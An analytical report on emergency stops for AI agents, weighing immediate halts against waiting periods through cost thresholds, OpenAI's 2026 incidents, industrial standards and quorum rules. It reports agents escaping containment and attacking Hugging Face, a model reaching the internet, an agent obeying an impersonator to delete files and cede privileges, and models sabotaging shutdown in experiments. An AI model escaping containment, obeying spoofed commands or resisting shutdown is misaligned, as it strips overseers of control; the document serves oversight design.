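Harm often grows with time. In July 2026, thousands of OpenAI's agents got out of a test environment, and hundreds of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. *OpenAI pauses training a second time* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI discovered the attack on 20 July and moved to shut it down. Agents breaking into other companies' systems can reach more of them every hour they keep running. The PocketOS deletion, by contrast, was over before anyone could have stopped it.

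Stopping usually keeps options open because people can restart a halted system but can't take back what a running one has done. A company can generally resume a training run from its last saved copy, but nobody can recall a message that an agent has already sent. A company keeps its options open in the same way when it holds on to an encryption key until a court has ruled. Stopping doesn't keep options open when the stop itself does something irreversible, as when a patient depends on the system to breathe.

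A stop also has to freeze any actions on hold. Suppose the online shop halts its agent on Monday evening, while the request to delete 40,000 accounts is still waiting. If held actions execute by default and the waiting period keeps running, the shop will still lose the accounts on Tuesday morning.

An attacker would get less from an emergency stop than from an expedited release. Stealing the right to release held actions would let them send money or delete a database, while stealing the right to stop a system would let them cause an outage. An outage may be serious, and people may have reasons to want one, but the company keeps its money and its data. This is true only if the command does nothing more than halt the system. A "stop" that also sold a fund's shares or wiped a server would be a consequential action and should wait like any other.

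Finally, deliberating after a stop works only if the evidence survives. If halting an agent erases its working memory, investigators may never find out what it was trying to do. They also can't watch a halted system to see whether it misbehaves again. But they can take their time, and the system won't change while they investigate.

### How likely an alarm has to be

When an alarm goes off, people can stop the system and then investigate, or investigate while it keeps running. The better choice depends on four quantities:

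- p, the chance that the alarm is true;
- h, the harm in dollars for each hour that a faulty system keeps running;
- d, the number of hours that people would spend deliberating;
- S, the cost in dollars of a needless stop.

Assume for now that deliberation would settle the matter correctly. If people deliberate first, a false alarm costs nothing, but a true one does h dollars of harm an hour for d hours. The expected cost is p·h·d. If they stop first, a true alarm costs nothing extra, because they would have had to stop the system anyway, but a false one costs S. The expected cost is (1 − p)·S. They should therefore stop at once if

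p·h·d > (1 − p)·S,

or equivalently if p is greater than S/(S + hd).

Suppose that a faulty system does $500,000 of harm an hour, deliberation takes 2.5 hours and a needless stop costs $100,000. The threshold is then 100,000/1,350,000, or 7.4%. A company that stopped its system on alarms with a 7.4% chance of being true would make 12 or 13 needless stops for every justified one and still break even. If the alarm had a 50% chance of being true, deliberating first would cost $625,000 on average, and stopping first would cost $50,000.

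| Change | Chance of a true alarm above which to stop at once |
|---|---|
| None | 7.4% |
| 30 minutes of deliberation | 28.6% |
| 24 hours of deliberation | 0.8% |
| Harm of $10,000 an hour | 80% |
| Needless stop costs $1 million | 44.4% |

The 24-hour row applies to a company that holds stops for as long as it holds bulk deletions. With a 30% chance that the alarm is true, the hold would cost $3.6 million on average, against $70,000 for an immediate stop. Under the same rule, however, if the fault does only $10,000 of harm an hour, people should spend the 2.5 hours investigating unless they are already fairly sure the alarm is true.

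The table treats S as fixed, which suits a system that is expensive to restart but cheap to leave idle. Often, though, most of the cost is downtime, so S grows with the length of the investigation. If downtime costs $40,000 an hour, a 2.5-hour investigation costs $100,000 and the threshold is again 7.4%. It stays at 7.4% for a 24-hour investigation, because the harm from a true alarm and the cost of a false one both grow in proportion to its length. For such a system, a long compulsory wait makes a bad decision more expensive but doesn't change which decision is right.

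Investigators can be wrong, but they can make much the same mistakes whether the system is running or halted, so their errors have limited bearing on whether to stop it first. If they dismiss a true alarm, a running system goes on doing harm and a halted one starts doing harm again after the restart. If they believe a false alarm, the company stops the system needlessly even after deliberating. If they believed one false alarm in five, deliberating first would avoid only four-fifths of the needless stops, and the threshold would fall from 7.4% to 6.0%.

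The hardest quantity to estimate is p. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026), a report from the safety organisation Apollo Research, describes how AI companies monitor the agents they use internally. Anthropic's monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, and people review about 50 of them. Most flags are presumably false or trivial, so the chance that any one is a true alarm may be far below 7.4%, and it would be absurd to halt every agent in the company for each flag.

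A stop can be narrower than that, however, and a narrow one wastes less work. If ending a single conversation wastes $5 of work, and a misbehaving agent does $100 of harm an hour, the threshold over 2.5 hours is 2%. OpenAI sells a service that can end a customer's conversation with an agent when it finds a potential problem, according to OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*. A flag from the service means only that the agent's actions "need review". The service can flag legitimate activity and miss real problems, so OpenAI tells customers to keep requiring human approval for consequential actions.

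### OpenAI's incident of 20 September 2026

The 2.5 hours in the example comes from a real case. On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI research model in training was trying to identify the author of a public blog post from biographical clues. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reports that the model should have been working offline, from a stored copy of the web, but reached the internet instead.

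OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert about 12 minutes after the agent first got an answer from outside, according to *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026). A member of staff acknowledged the alert three minutes later. The run should also have stopped automatically, but it kept going. OpenAI blamed that failure for "confusion around whether it should have been stopped" in its incident report, as quoted in *What Would It Take to Restart?* (Zinner, 2026). Someone stopped the run by hand about two and a half hours after the alert.

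People who expect a machine to stop itself in an emergency may assume there is no emergency if it is still running. An automatic stop that usually works could therefore make people slower to act when it fails, unless they have instructions for that case.

The delay seems to have done little harm. The agent sent out 14 questions that contained clues about the blogger, got mostly unhelpful replies and told its user that it couldn't identify them. But staff could not have known this would happen when they got the alert. They knew that an agent had got out of an environment meant to contain it, two months after other OpenAI agents had done the same and attacked Hugging Face.

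OpenAI had tried to prevent this kind of delay. After the July attack, it paused one type of training for two weeks while it strengthened its defences and extended its monitoring. It also announced a deadline for dealing with alerts. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that a flagged process must halt immediately if staff cannot confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false. If OpenAI had followed that rule on 20 September, the run would have ended about two hours earlier.

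The 30-minute rule is a compromise between stopping at once and deliberating first. It gives people time to dismiss an obvious false alarm, and it stops the system if they remain unsure. Without that default, a group that can't agree would keep discussing while the system runs. In the example, half an hour of deliberation is worthwhile only if the chance of a true alarm is below 28.6%, so staff who think the alarm is probably true shouldn't use the full 30 minutes.

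Before an experiment like this, a laboratory writes a safety case, an argument that the experiment can proceed safely. OpenAI's safety case assumed that the model couldn't get online and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. Zinner points out that the public summary of these assumptions doesn't cover what should happen after a detection, though the full internal version may. The monitoring was also less reliable than this one quick alert suggests. When OpenAI went back through its logs, it found other requests that had reached the internet and whose seriousness the monitor had underestimated, sometimes because the agent had got nothing useful from them.

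OpenAI then paused all training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until it had confirmed the repair and retested its defences. It also decided never to resume training the model involved. That pause must have cost far more than halting one run two hours sooner, but the two costs aren't directly comparable, because OpenAI already knew the alarm was real when it ordered the pause.

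### Detection, decision and halt

Pistillo and colleagues divide the time a company takes to deal with a misbehaving agent into three lags: from the agent's action to the monitor's flag, from the flag to a person's review, and from the review to a remedy. They illustrate these with OpenAI's September incident. For an emergency stop, it helps to divide this time slightly differently, counting everything people do before giving the command as one part.

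| Part of the response | Start and end | OpenAI's incident | What shortens it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | From the first harmful action to the alert | About 12 minutes | Better monitoring |
| Decision | From the alert to the command to stop | Up to 2.5 hours, including three minutes before anyone acknowledged the alert | Clear instructions, enough reviewers, no compulsory wait |
| Halt | From the command until the system is still | Unknown, but part of the same 2.5 hours | Reliable controls that engineers test |

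An exemption from the waiting period removes only the delay that a rule adds to the decision. None of the published accounts mentions a waiting period that delayed OpenAI's stop. Staff lost the time because they weren't sure they should stop the run, and permission to skip a wait would not have resolved that doubt. The incident is therefore better evidence for a default such as the 30-minute rule than for an exemption.

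The 162 minutes between the agent's first contact with the internet and the end of the run indirectly support the exemption. If the manual stop worked quickly once someone used it, the decision to use it took more than nine-tenths of that time. People are already slow at this stage when no rule makes them wait. Adding a compulsory 24-hour hold would have left the agent online until the following day, even though everyone agreed that it should be off.

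Detection can easily take longer than it did at OpenAI. Some monitors check a conversation only after it has finished, when a stop is too late to affect it. Pistillo and colleagues quote Anthropic's statement that its human reviews "almost always happen within a week". A right to stop a system immediately has little value if people don't learn of the problem until days later.

A sudden rush of alarms also slows the decision. Pistillo and colleagues imagine an incident that produces 5,000 flags at a company whose staff can review about 50 transcripts a week. At that pace the backlog would take almost two years to clear, though staff could presumably work faster in an emergency. Unless the company halted the agents before starting the review, they would keep acting and adding flags to the backlog.

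Blocking single actions is a milder response that needs no emergency stop. But Pistillo and colleagues note that the agent can keep looking for another way to do the same thing, faster than any reviewer can keep up with. Blocking works well against mistakes, because an agent that has misread its instructions may accept the correction. If the agent is actively working around its restrictions, the company needs to halt the whole run.

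The halt is now the shortest part, at least at OpenAI. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a system, introduced in November 2026, that tracks every job in which a model produces output for the company's research and halts that output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. That is less than half a percent of the two and a half hours in September. The models' output also stops if Control Room itself goes down, so OpenAI accepts some needless stops to avoid ever running models that it can't halt.

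That speed applies to computers under OpenAI's control. Stan, citing Bloomberg, reports that large models run in data centres around the world, designed to keep working when any one part fails, and that a company may not control all of them. Such a model has no single switch. Two days before OpenAI's automatic shutdown failed, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, ordered state officials to advance a kill switch for the most capable models and to check regularly that it works. Those checks matter because the run on 20 September continued when the shutdown meant to stop it didn't work.

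### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Financial firms learned about slow stops earlier, and at greater expense. On 1 August 2012, Knight Capital, an American trading firm, lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. According to a 2013 US Securities and Exchange Commission order against the company, a technician had copied new trading software to seven of Knight's eight servers but missed the eighth. On that server, incoming orders set off a function the firm no longer used, which kept buying and selling after it had filled the customers' orders. The system made about four million trades while handling 212 orders.

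Knight lost an average of more than $10 million a minute. Even if a needless stop would have cost it $10 million in lost business, deliberating for ten minutes would have been worthwhile only if the chance of a real fault was below 9%. Once unwanted trades were going out in large numbers, that chance was close to 100%.

Knight's staff tried to find and repair the fault while the system kept trading. Thinking the new software was the cause, they removed it from the seven servers that had it. This left the old function active on those servers too, and the losses grew faster. If they had disconnected the system first, the same wrong guess would only have delayed the repair. Knight had no written procedure for such an incident, so its engineers had to decide what to do while it was happening.

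Knight had also missed early signs of the error. Before the market opened that morning, its computers sent staff 97 emails that referred to the error, but the firm had not designed those emails as alerts, and nobody acted on them. An exemption from a waiting period would not have changed that, and a stop could not have reversed the trades. Knight would still have owned billions of dollars of shares it had never meant to buy, and would have had to sell them at whatever price it could get.

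### Rules that already require an immediate stop

Since January 2018, an EU regulation has required firms that trade by algorithm to have what it calls "kill functionality". A firm must be able to immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders on every exchange it uses. It must also know which algorithm and which trader or client each order came from, so that it can cancel one algorithm's orders without touching the rest, which limits the harm from a needless stop. The firm's monitoring must also raise an alert within five seconds of the event that triggers it.

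Machinery has the oldest and most detailed rules for emergency stops. The international standard, ISO 13850, requires a stop that is always available, that overrides the machine's other functions and that a person can trigger with a single action. It is usually a red button on a yellow background. A factory that held the stop command for review would not meet the standard.

The standard doesn't always require cutting the power at once. Designers can instead keep it on for a controlled stop, so that a heavy spinning drum, for instance, can use its brakes. Either way, the machine starts to stop as soon as someone presses the button. An AI agent might likewise need a moment to finish writing a file that it would otherwise leave corrupted.

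ISO 13850 also puts deliberation after the stop. The button stays in until someone deliberately releases it. Releasing it must not restart the machine; a person has to give a separate command to do that. Under the standard, an emergency stop can add to guards and other protections but not replace them. Similarly, an AI company with an emergency stop would still need waiting periods for actions that do damage in seconds.

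These precedents give the exemption some support, because engineers and regulators settled on the same arrangement in two fields with long experience of accidents. But a worker can usually see that a colleague's sleeve has caught in a press, and a needless stop loses only a few minutes of production. With AI agents, the alarm is harder to interpret and the consequences of a needless stop vary much more.

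For AI itself, the main legal requirement is Article 14 of the EU AI Act. It covers "high-risk" systems, such as those that select job applicants or decide who gets credit. Their makers must design them so that the people overseeing them can halt them in a safe state with a "stop" button or something similar. The article sets no time limit for the halt and doesn't mention a waiting period. When a system identifies someone by their face or another physical trait, at least two people must normally confirm the match before anyone acts on it, but Article 14 doesn't require such confirmation before someone presses the stop button.

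These obligations were due to begin in August 2026, but a change to the law that year postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems used in areas such as recruitment and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as lifts. The Act also exempts research and testing on AI systems before they reach the market, so a training run like the one OpenAI struggled to stop would fall outside Article 14 even after those dates.

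## The case against: when stopping does harm or the exemption is abused

Article 14 calls for a halt "in a safe state", but a stopped system can still be dangerous. Robotaxis are the best-documented example, because they usually respond to trouble by stopping.

### Robotaxis that stopped in traffic

On the evening of 31 March 2026, more than 100 driverless taxis run by Baidu's Apollo Go service stopped in traffic in Wuhan. The Next Web's *More than 100 Baidu robotaxis froze mid-traffic in Wuhan* (2026) describes cars in the middle lane of ring roads with traffic passing on both sides. Passengers trapped inside called the police, who later said nobody was hurt. The police blamed a "system failure", according to Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026). Industry analysts told TechNode (2026) that faulty software or a lost connection to Baidu's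 servers may have triggered a built-in "safe stop", but nobody has confirmed this. S&P Global's *Mainland China halts new Level 4 robo-taxi licenses* reports that China then stopped issuing new licences for autonomous vehicles.

A stopped car can also harm people outside it. *When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues, 2026) collects public reports of such cases. In 2023, about ten robotaxis stopped together in a San Francisco neighbourhood and blocked its narrow streets. In 2026, one stopped in front of an ambulance on its way to a fatal shooting in Austin, Texas. The collection can't show how often this happens, or how many crashes the same cautious behaviour prevented.

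During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, some of Waymo's robotaxis stopped in the middle of intersections and other drivers had to swerve around them, Fortune (2025) reported. The cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a person to confirm that they can proceed. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars got through more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that so many asked for confirmation at once that a backlog formed. If the stopped cars were waiting for an answer, the incident counts against approval gates at least as much as against stopping. Waymo later suspended its service in a safer way, by telling the cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to their depots in waves.

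### The Cruise collision

Pulling over can do harm too. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs what happened next. The robotaxi hit her at 18.6 miles an hour, ran over her and stopped less than two seconds after the impact. About a twentieth of a second later, it started moving again to pull over, with the pedestrian underneath, and dragged her about 20 feet. It stopped only because her body was making a wheel slip, and otherwise might have gone on for 100 feet.

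Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) explains that the software had mistaken the crash for a side collision and responded by pulling out of traffic. The recall covered the software in 950 vehicles, which Cruise rewrote so that a car in the same situation would stay where it was.

The first stop was therefore right, and the dragging came from a new movement meant to make the car safer. The definition of an emergency stop allows such movements when the system needs them to reach a safe state, and the crash shows the risk of allowing them. Cruise's remote staff connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, but it was already pulling over. Koopman argues that the car should have needed their permission to move again. Even a ten-second delay before pulling over might have been enough, since the staff could see and hear from the recording that the car had hit someone.

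A car can't always stay where it is. *Automated vehicles* (2026) notes that stopping in a motorway lane is not usually safe, and that the hard shoulder usually carries the least risk. Designers have to decide which risk is worse for each kind of road and fault.

### Cutting the power or stopping under control

Machine designers face a similar choice. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) describes two of the stop categories in IEC 60204-1, an international machinery standard. A category 0 stop cuts the power immediately. A category 1 stop brings the machine to rest under control and then cuts the power. Chemical plants need an even more careful sequence, because an abrupt halt can cause the leak or runaway reaction it was meant to prevent.

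For an AI agent, a category 0 stop would immediately end its processes and cut off all its access. In a category 1 stop, the agent would accept no new work, finish or cancel its current step, and save a record before being shut down in the same way. If a faulty agent does $500,000 of harm an hour, taking two extra minutes to stop it costs about $17,000 when the alarm is real. The category 1 stop is better if an immediate stop would do more damage than that.

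A controlled stop depends on a reliable controller. At Cruise, the software that misclassified the collision also determined the response. If people suspect that an agent's judgement is at fault, separate software should wind down the agent's work and cut the agent off if the wind-down overruns a deadline.

A safe state also has to last. In July 2013, an engineer parked a train carrying 7.7 million litres of crude oil on a slope above Lac-Mégantic, Quebec, held by a combination of hand brakes and air brakes. Later that night the locomotive caught fire, and firefighters shut it down as the railway's instructions directed. This cut off the air supply to the brakes. As the pressure leaked away, the train rolled downhill, derailed and exploded in the centre of the town, killing 47 people. Stopping an AI agent can also cause a delayed failure. If the agent has been clearing space on a nearly full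 server, halting it in the evening may crash the server overnight.

These accidents are a good reason to design and test the safe state before anyone needs it. They don't justify delaying the stop command, since a reviewer who gets an alarm can't redesign the system in an hour. Some systems, such as an aircraft in flight or a patient's ventilator, have no safe halted state. For these, the emergency command should hand control to a person or a backup system. Engineers must test this handover and the organisation must authorise it in advance, because it starts something new.

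### When other people depend on the system

Even a technically safe halt can be expensive. In the earlier break-even example, a needless stop cost $100,000, and stopping at once was justified if the alarm had more than a 7.4% chance of being true. If a needless stop costs $10 million and nothing else changes, that threshold rises to 89%. "If in doubt, stop" would then be bad advice, because for an alarm as likely to be true as false, stopping first would cost $5 million on average, while investigating first would cost $625,000.

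The harm may also continue after the halt ends. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, the US government suspended deepwater drilling for six months. Perez reports that drilling rigs left the Gulf of Mexico and that two drilling companies later went bankrupt.

The best remedy is usually a narrower stop. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), an analysis from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), points out that each part of an AI system allows both narrow and broad interventions. For example, a network operator can block one address or many, and a data centre can disconnect one chip or the whole building. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* likewise recommends a range of responses, from slowing an agent down to pausing, isolating and finally terminating it.

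Suppose a narrow stop costs $200,000 if it is needless and prevents 80% of the harm if it is justified. The threshold is then

200,000/(200,000 + 0.8 × 1,250,000),

or 17%, where $1,250,000 is the harm that a faulty system does in 2.5 hours. If the alarm has a 50% chance of being true, the narrow stop costs $225,000 on average. That is much less than either a full stop or an investigation with the system still running.

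A company can use a narrow stop only if it has built the controls for one. In June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from its models Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. According to Perez, Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. Worldwide access to Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

Choosing the right stop can also take too long. CSET's analysis recommends asking where the incident comes from, which measure will halt it with the least disruption, who controls that measure and how to check that it worked. Staff who start on these questions during an incident could easily use up the 2.5 hours that the exemption was meant to save, so they should work out the answers for likely incidents beforehand. Even then, a narrow stop may miss a fault that has spread. Feldgoise and colleagues expect that if an agent has escaped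 without its operator's knowledge, stopping it may need broader measures and coordination between several organisations.

A fallback plan reduces the cost of any stop. *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'* (McEachran, 2026) advises organisations to prepare for a shutdown of the AI tools they use, as the US Congress considers several bills on the subject. If a fallback cut the cost of a needless stop from $10 million to $1 million, the threshold for stopping would fall from 89% to 44%. But people have to practise the fallback, because a company that has given all its bookings to an agent may have nobody who remembers how to take one by hand.

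Where a needless stop would still be very expensive, operators should investigate most alarms before stopping. But this doesn't justify a compulsory wait, because the exemption permits an immediate stop but doesn't require one. A waiting period would also delay an operator who was 99% sure a stop was needed.

### False and malicious stops

People misuse emergency stops. Perez cites Greater Anglia, a British train company that recorded 219 malicious uses of passenger alarms in 2018. These caused more than 4,100 minutes of delay, about 19 minutes each.

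An AI agent may be easier to fool than a train driver. In another case Perez describes, a stranger changed their display name to match that of an agent's owner and then gave the agent instructions. The agent shut itself down, deleted its files and gave the stranger its administrative privileges. A stop command needs a better identity check than a display name, and it should never delete files or hand over privileges. Someone with real authority may also misuse the stop, perhaps to delay a rival team's launch or to profit from a bet that the company's shares will fall.

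Four safeguards can limit this, but each may get in the way during a real emergency.

| Safeguard | Effect on misuse | Cost in a real emergency |
|---|---|---|
| Logging | Shows who stopped the system and when | Almost nothing if automatic, but a delay if the operator must write a reason first |
| Limited scope | Keeps operators from halting systems outside their responsibility | A fault that spreads to another system continues until someone else acts |
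| Automatic expiry | Prevents a stop from becoming a permanent veto | A faulty system may restart before anyone has repaired it |
| Later review | Discourages careless and self-interested stops | Operators who fear blame may hesitate |

Letting the stop expire is the riskiest of these. If a stop lapsed after four hours but the investigation took 24, a system causing $500,000 of harm an hour could cause another $10 million before anyone confirmed the fault. It is safer for the operator's authority to expire while the system stays off, so that someone else has to decide what happens next.

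Later review does little harm if the reviewers judge the decision by what the operator knew at the time. A manager who treated every needless stop as a mistake would teach staff to wait for certainty, although even a weak alarm can justify a stop.

Escalators show the danger of worrying too much about misuse of an emergency stop. Washington's transit authority once avoided publicising the emergency buttons on its escalators because it feared that pranksters would press them and make riders fall. It put up prominent signs only after an escalator caught a rider's clothing and strangled them. In the Boston area, riders walked past a man trapped in an escalator for more than 20 minutes in February 2026, and he later died. The local transit authority then ran a campaign telling people to use the button. When the same escalator trapped someone else in July, it was stopped within about two minutes.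 One rescue can't prove that the campaign worked, but publicity costs little and people can die if riders don't know about the button.

Perez studied 1,213 recorded AI incidents and found that nobody had stopped the system in about 80% of them. A database of harmful incidents naturally contains many failures to stop and few needless stops, so although the finding may suggest that people stop AI systems too rarely, it can't show which error is more common overall.

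### Emergency powers that release new actions

If an organisation lets people skip the waiting period in an emergency, they may start to call anything urgent an emergency. Two cryptocurrency thefts show that a fast route can be dangerous when it allows actions other than stopping.

A five-person Security Council held Drift's most powerful controls. Any two members could approve an administrative change, and BlockSec's *Drift Protocol Incident* (2026) found that the waiting period was set to zero. The thieves tricked two members into signing transactions whose purpose they didn't understand. Such signatures normally expire within minutes, but the thieves used a feature that keeps them valid indefinitely. On 27 March, Drift changed the council's membership, which cancelled the signatures the thieves had collected. Within three days, the thieves had apparently obtained new ones.

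On 1 April they used these to make themselves administrators. They then created a market for a worthless token, set its price, loosened the withdrawal limits and borrowed real assets against the token. In about 12 minutes they made 31 withdrawals worth $285 million. The company put the loss at about $280 million, according to Bloomberg Law's *A $280 Million Crypto Hack Exposes a Human Weak Link in DeFi* (2026).

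BlockSec argues that a waiting period would have given Drift time to spot the transfer of control and block it. That is probably right, provided somebody was notified. The accounts the thieves used to store the signatures had been visible on a public ledger since 23 March, but this evidently didn't lead anyone to stop them.

Beanstalk, a project that issued a digital currency meant to be worth one dollar, normally held votes on a proposal for about a week, but its emergency procedure let a two-thirds majority carry one out after a single day. In April 2022, an attacker submitted a proposal to hand over the project's funds and waited a day. The attacker then borrowed about $1 billion in cryptocurrency, used it to gain a two-thirds majority, passed the proposal and repaid the loan, all within one transaction. Beanstalk lost about $182 million. The one-day wait was too short, since nobody examined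 the proposal properly before it ended, and the vote left no time for anyone to object.

At both Drift and Beanstalk, the fast route let people carry out new actions. If two signatures at Drift, or two-thirds of the votes at Beanstalk, had only been enough to pause the system, the attackers could have caused an outage but not taken the money.

A fast stop might have helped Drift. Garcia (2026) reports in *Latest crypto hack sees thieves make off with $280 million* that the company suspended deposits and withdrawals. If the money left at a steady rate, halting withdrawals after three minutes would have saved about three-quarters of it. But by then the thieves had become administrators, so the stop would have worked only if administrators couldn't cancel it. The power to stop a system should therefore be separate from the power to change its rules.

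### Telling a stop from an action

Many emergency commands fall between a simple halt and a new action. One way to sort them is to ask whether the command only removes a system's ability to act, and whether someone can restore that ability without loss. The table applies this test.

| Command | Exempt from the wait? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Pause an agent and freeze its held actions | Yes | Both can resume later |
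| Suspend the agent's passwords and keys | Yes | Someone can restore them |
| Delete an encryption key | No | Data may become permanently unreadable |
| Remove other people's access | No, unless authorised in advance | It could lock out the people who are dealing with the emergency |
| Disconnect the agent's server from the network | Yes | Someone can reconnect it |
| Cancel a half-finished change | Yes | It is part of reaching a safe state |
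| Restore yesterday's backup | No | It erases everything that people have done since |

The word "rollback" covers both of the last two commands. Databases routinely cancel a change that fails part-way through, before anyone can rely on it. Restoring a backup or returning to an older version of the software is much riskier. At Knight Capital, removing the new code made the losses grow faster. An organisation can usually halt the system first, then take time to review the rollback. If the downtime is too expensive, it can use an expedited release for that one command.

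Revoking access is safe only when it targets the faulty system. If one of the shop's agents is misusing a key, suspending the key stops the agent and any copies that share it. But a thief who could revoke anyone's access might start by locking out the security team. An organisation that needs to suspend employees' accounts quickly, such as after a password theft, can authorise in advance the suspension of one account at a time.

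Isolating a network passes the test, but its effects may be very broad. Disconnecting one test server affects almost nobody, whereas disconnecting a hospital may cut doctors off from patients' records. A hospital may still have to disconnect at once during a cyberattack, so it needs a plan for working offline. If the agent runs inside the isolated network, it may also keep working there after operators can no longer send it commands. Operators should therefore halt it before they disconnect the network, unless the delay would let it escape.

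### Copies and commands already sent

Stopping an agent doesn't recall what it has already sent. If the shop's agent has given a mailing company 500 emails to send on Tuesday, stopping the agent on Monday leaves them in the company's queue. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) likewise argues that an off switch for larger systems works well when people can identify the danger in time and reach the components involved, but may fail once several systems and organisations are carrying the activity forward.

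Perez notes that an agent's developer, the company that uses it and the provider of its computers can each stop part of it but not all of it. However, a model only produces text, and ordinary software uses accounts and keys to turn that text into actions. People who can't find every copy of an agent may still be able to close the accounts the copies share.

The victim of an attack can also block it. Perez reports that Hugging Face detected and stopped the July 2026 attack without knowing where it came from, and that OpenAI took another four days to trace it to its own agents. During those four days, an emergency stop at OpenAI would not have helped against the attack, because nobody there knew to use it.

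An agent may also resist being stopped. Perez describes an experiment by Schlatter and colleagues with more than 100,000 trials of 13 models, in which some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97% of runs to finish a task. The tests were artificial. In a benchmark with more realistic scenarios, the rate of resistance to shutdown was about 16%, among the lowest for the kinds of misbehaviour measured. Even 16% is far too high for a stop that works by asking the model to halt, so the control has to be somewhere the agent can't reach.

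These limits also make delay more harmful. An agent that sends ten messages a minute sends another 1,500 during 2.5 hours of deliberation and 14,400 during a 24-hour hold.

Someone then has to deal with the messages and commands that got out. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* makes whoever controls the agent's working environment responsible for halting the agent and, where necessary, reversing its effects. To reverse them, the shop would need a record of every command the agent had sent and which had already taken effect. It could immediately ask the mailing company to hold the 500 emails, because they can still go out later. If the agent had also placed 500 orders with suppliers, cancelling them all would be a new consequential action and should go through the usual waiting period.

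## Who may stop a system, and who may restart it

If an emergency stop skips the waiting period, nobody reviews the command before it takes effect, so it matters who can give it. A company could let any one authorised operator issue a stop, require a quorum, or leave the decision to senior management. A government could also claim the power.

| Holder of the stop | Likely speed | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
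| Any one operator | Minutes | One person can make a mistake or misuse the stop |
| A quorum of operators | Minutes, if enough people answer | Too few people may answer |
| Senior management | Hours, unless a manager is on call | Managers have to answer for the cost of a stop |
| A government | Hours or days | Officials may learn of the problem only when the company tells them |

A company can give more than one holder the power to stop a system. If each can act without the others, the system halts at the first stop command. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of rocket launches, where a controller asks every station in turn and a single "no-go" holds the rocket on the ground.

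### One operator or three

Suppose a company has five authorised operators and can reach each of them within five minutes with a probability of 0.7. Assume that their absences are independent, and that everyone the company reaches agrees that the system must stop. If one operator is enough, the stop is unavailable only when all five are out of reach. The chance of that is 0.3^5, or 0.24%, so the stop is available 99.8% of the time. If three must agree, the company has to reach at least three of the five. The chance of that is

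10 × 0.7^3 × 0.3^2 + 5 × 0.7^4 × 0.3 + 0.7^5 = 83.7%,

where 10 and 5 are the numbers of ways to choose three and four people out of five.

Requiring a quorum prevents needless stops much better than letting any one operator stop the system. Suppose each of five operators independently decides to make a needless stop in 1% of months. If one operator is enough, a needless stop happens in 1 − 0.99^5, or 4.9%, of months, which is about once every 20 months. If three must agree, a needless stop happens only when three operators make the same mistake in the same month, which is about once in 100,000 months.

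| Operators who must agree | Stop available within five minutes | Months with a needless stop |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.8% | 4.9% |
| 2 | 96.9% | 0.1% |
| 3 | 83.7% | 0.001% |
| 4 | 52.8% | Almost none |
| 5 | 16.8% | Almost none |

Which rule is better depends on the costs and on how often emergencies happen. In the earlier example, a faulty system did $500,000 of harm an hour and a needless stop cost $100,000. With those figures, the one-person rule wastes about $4,900 a month on needless stops, and the three-person rule wastes about a dollar. But the three-person rule fails in an extra 16% of emergencies. If each failure lets the system run for another hour, that adds about $80,000 to the expected cost of an emergency. The one-person rule is therefore cheaper if real emergencies come more often than about once every 16 months.

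Whether a quorum of two costs less than the one-person rule depends partly on how long the second person needs to understand the problem. If that took no time, the quorum would be cheaper by the same arithmetic, unless emergencies came more often than every three months. If it takes ten minutes, the system does another $83,000 of harm in the meantime, and the one-person rule is cheaper as long as there is an emergency at least every 20 months.

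The answer changes when many people depend on the system. If a needless stop costs $10 million, the one-person rule wastes about $490,000 a month, and the company should probably require two people for a full stop. It could still let one person order a narrower stop, such as halting a single agent.

### When operators fail together

These figures hold only if the operators succeed or fail independently, and often they don't. For example, they may all use the same login system. If that system is down 2% of the time, the availability of the one-person stop falls to 97.8%. The stop is then unavailable about nine times as often as before, and adding operators cannot raise its availability above 98%.

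The login system may also be most likely to fail when someone needs to use the emergency stop. On 4 October 2021, a mistake during maintenance cut Facebook's data centres off from the internet for about six hours. The company's engineers later explained that the outage also broke many of the internal tools they would normally use to repair such a fault, and that security measures slowed the staff who went to the data centres. An AI agent attacking its own company's network could do similar damage.

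Holidays can also make several operators unreachable at once. If the chance of reaching each operator drops to 0.2 on a public holiday, the one-person stop is available 67% of the time and the three-person stop only 6%. In 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, an internal service that OpenAI's agents were misusing became unstable and went down on 4 July, a US public holiday, and the company's security response began the next day. The report does not attribute the delay to the holiday.

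Shared causes also make the table's figure for needless stops too low. If a faulty alarm display convinces all five operators in 1% of months that something is wrong, the three-person rule produces a needless stop in 1% of months, about a thousand times the table's rate. A thief who breaks into the login system can pose as three operators almost as easily as one. At Drift, two members of the Security Council fell for the same trick.

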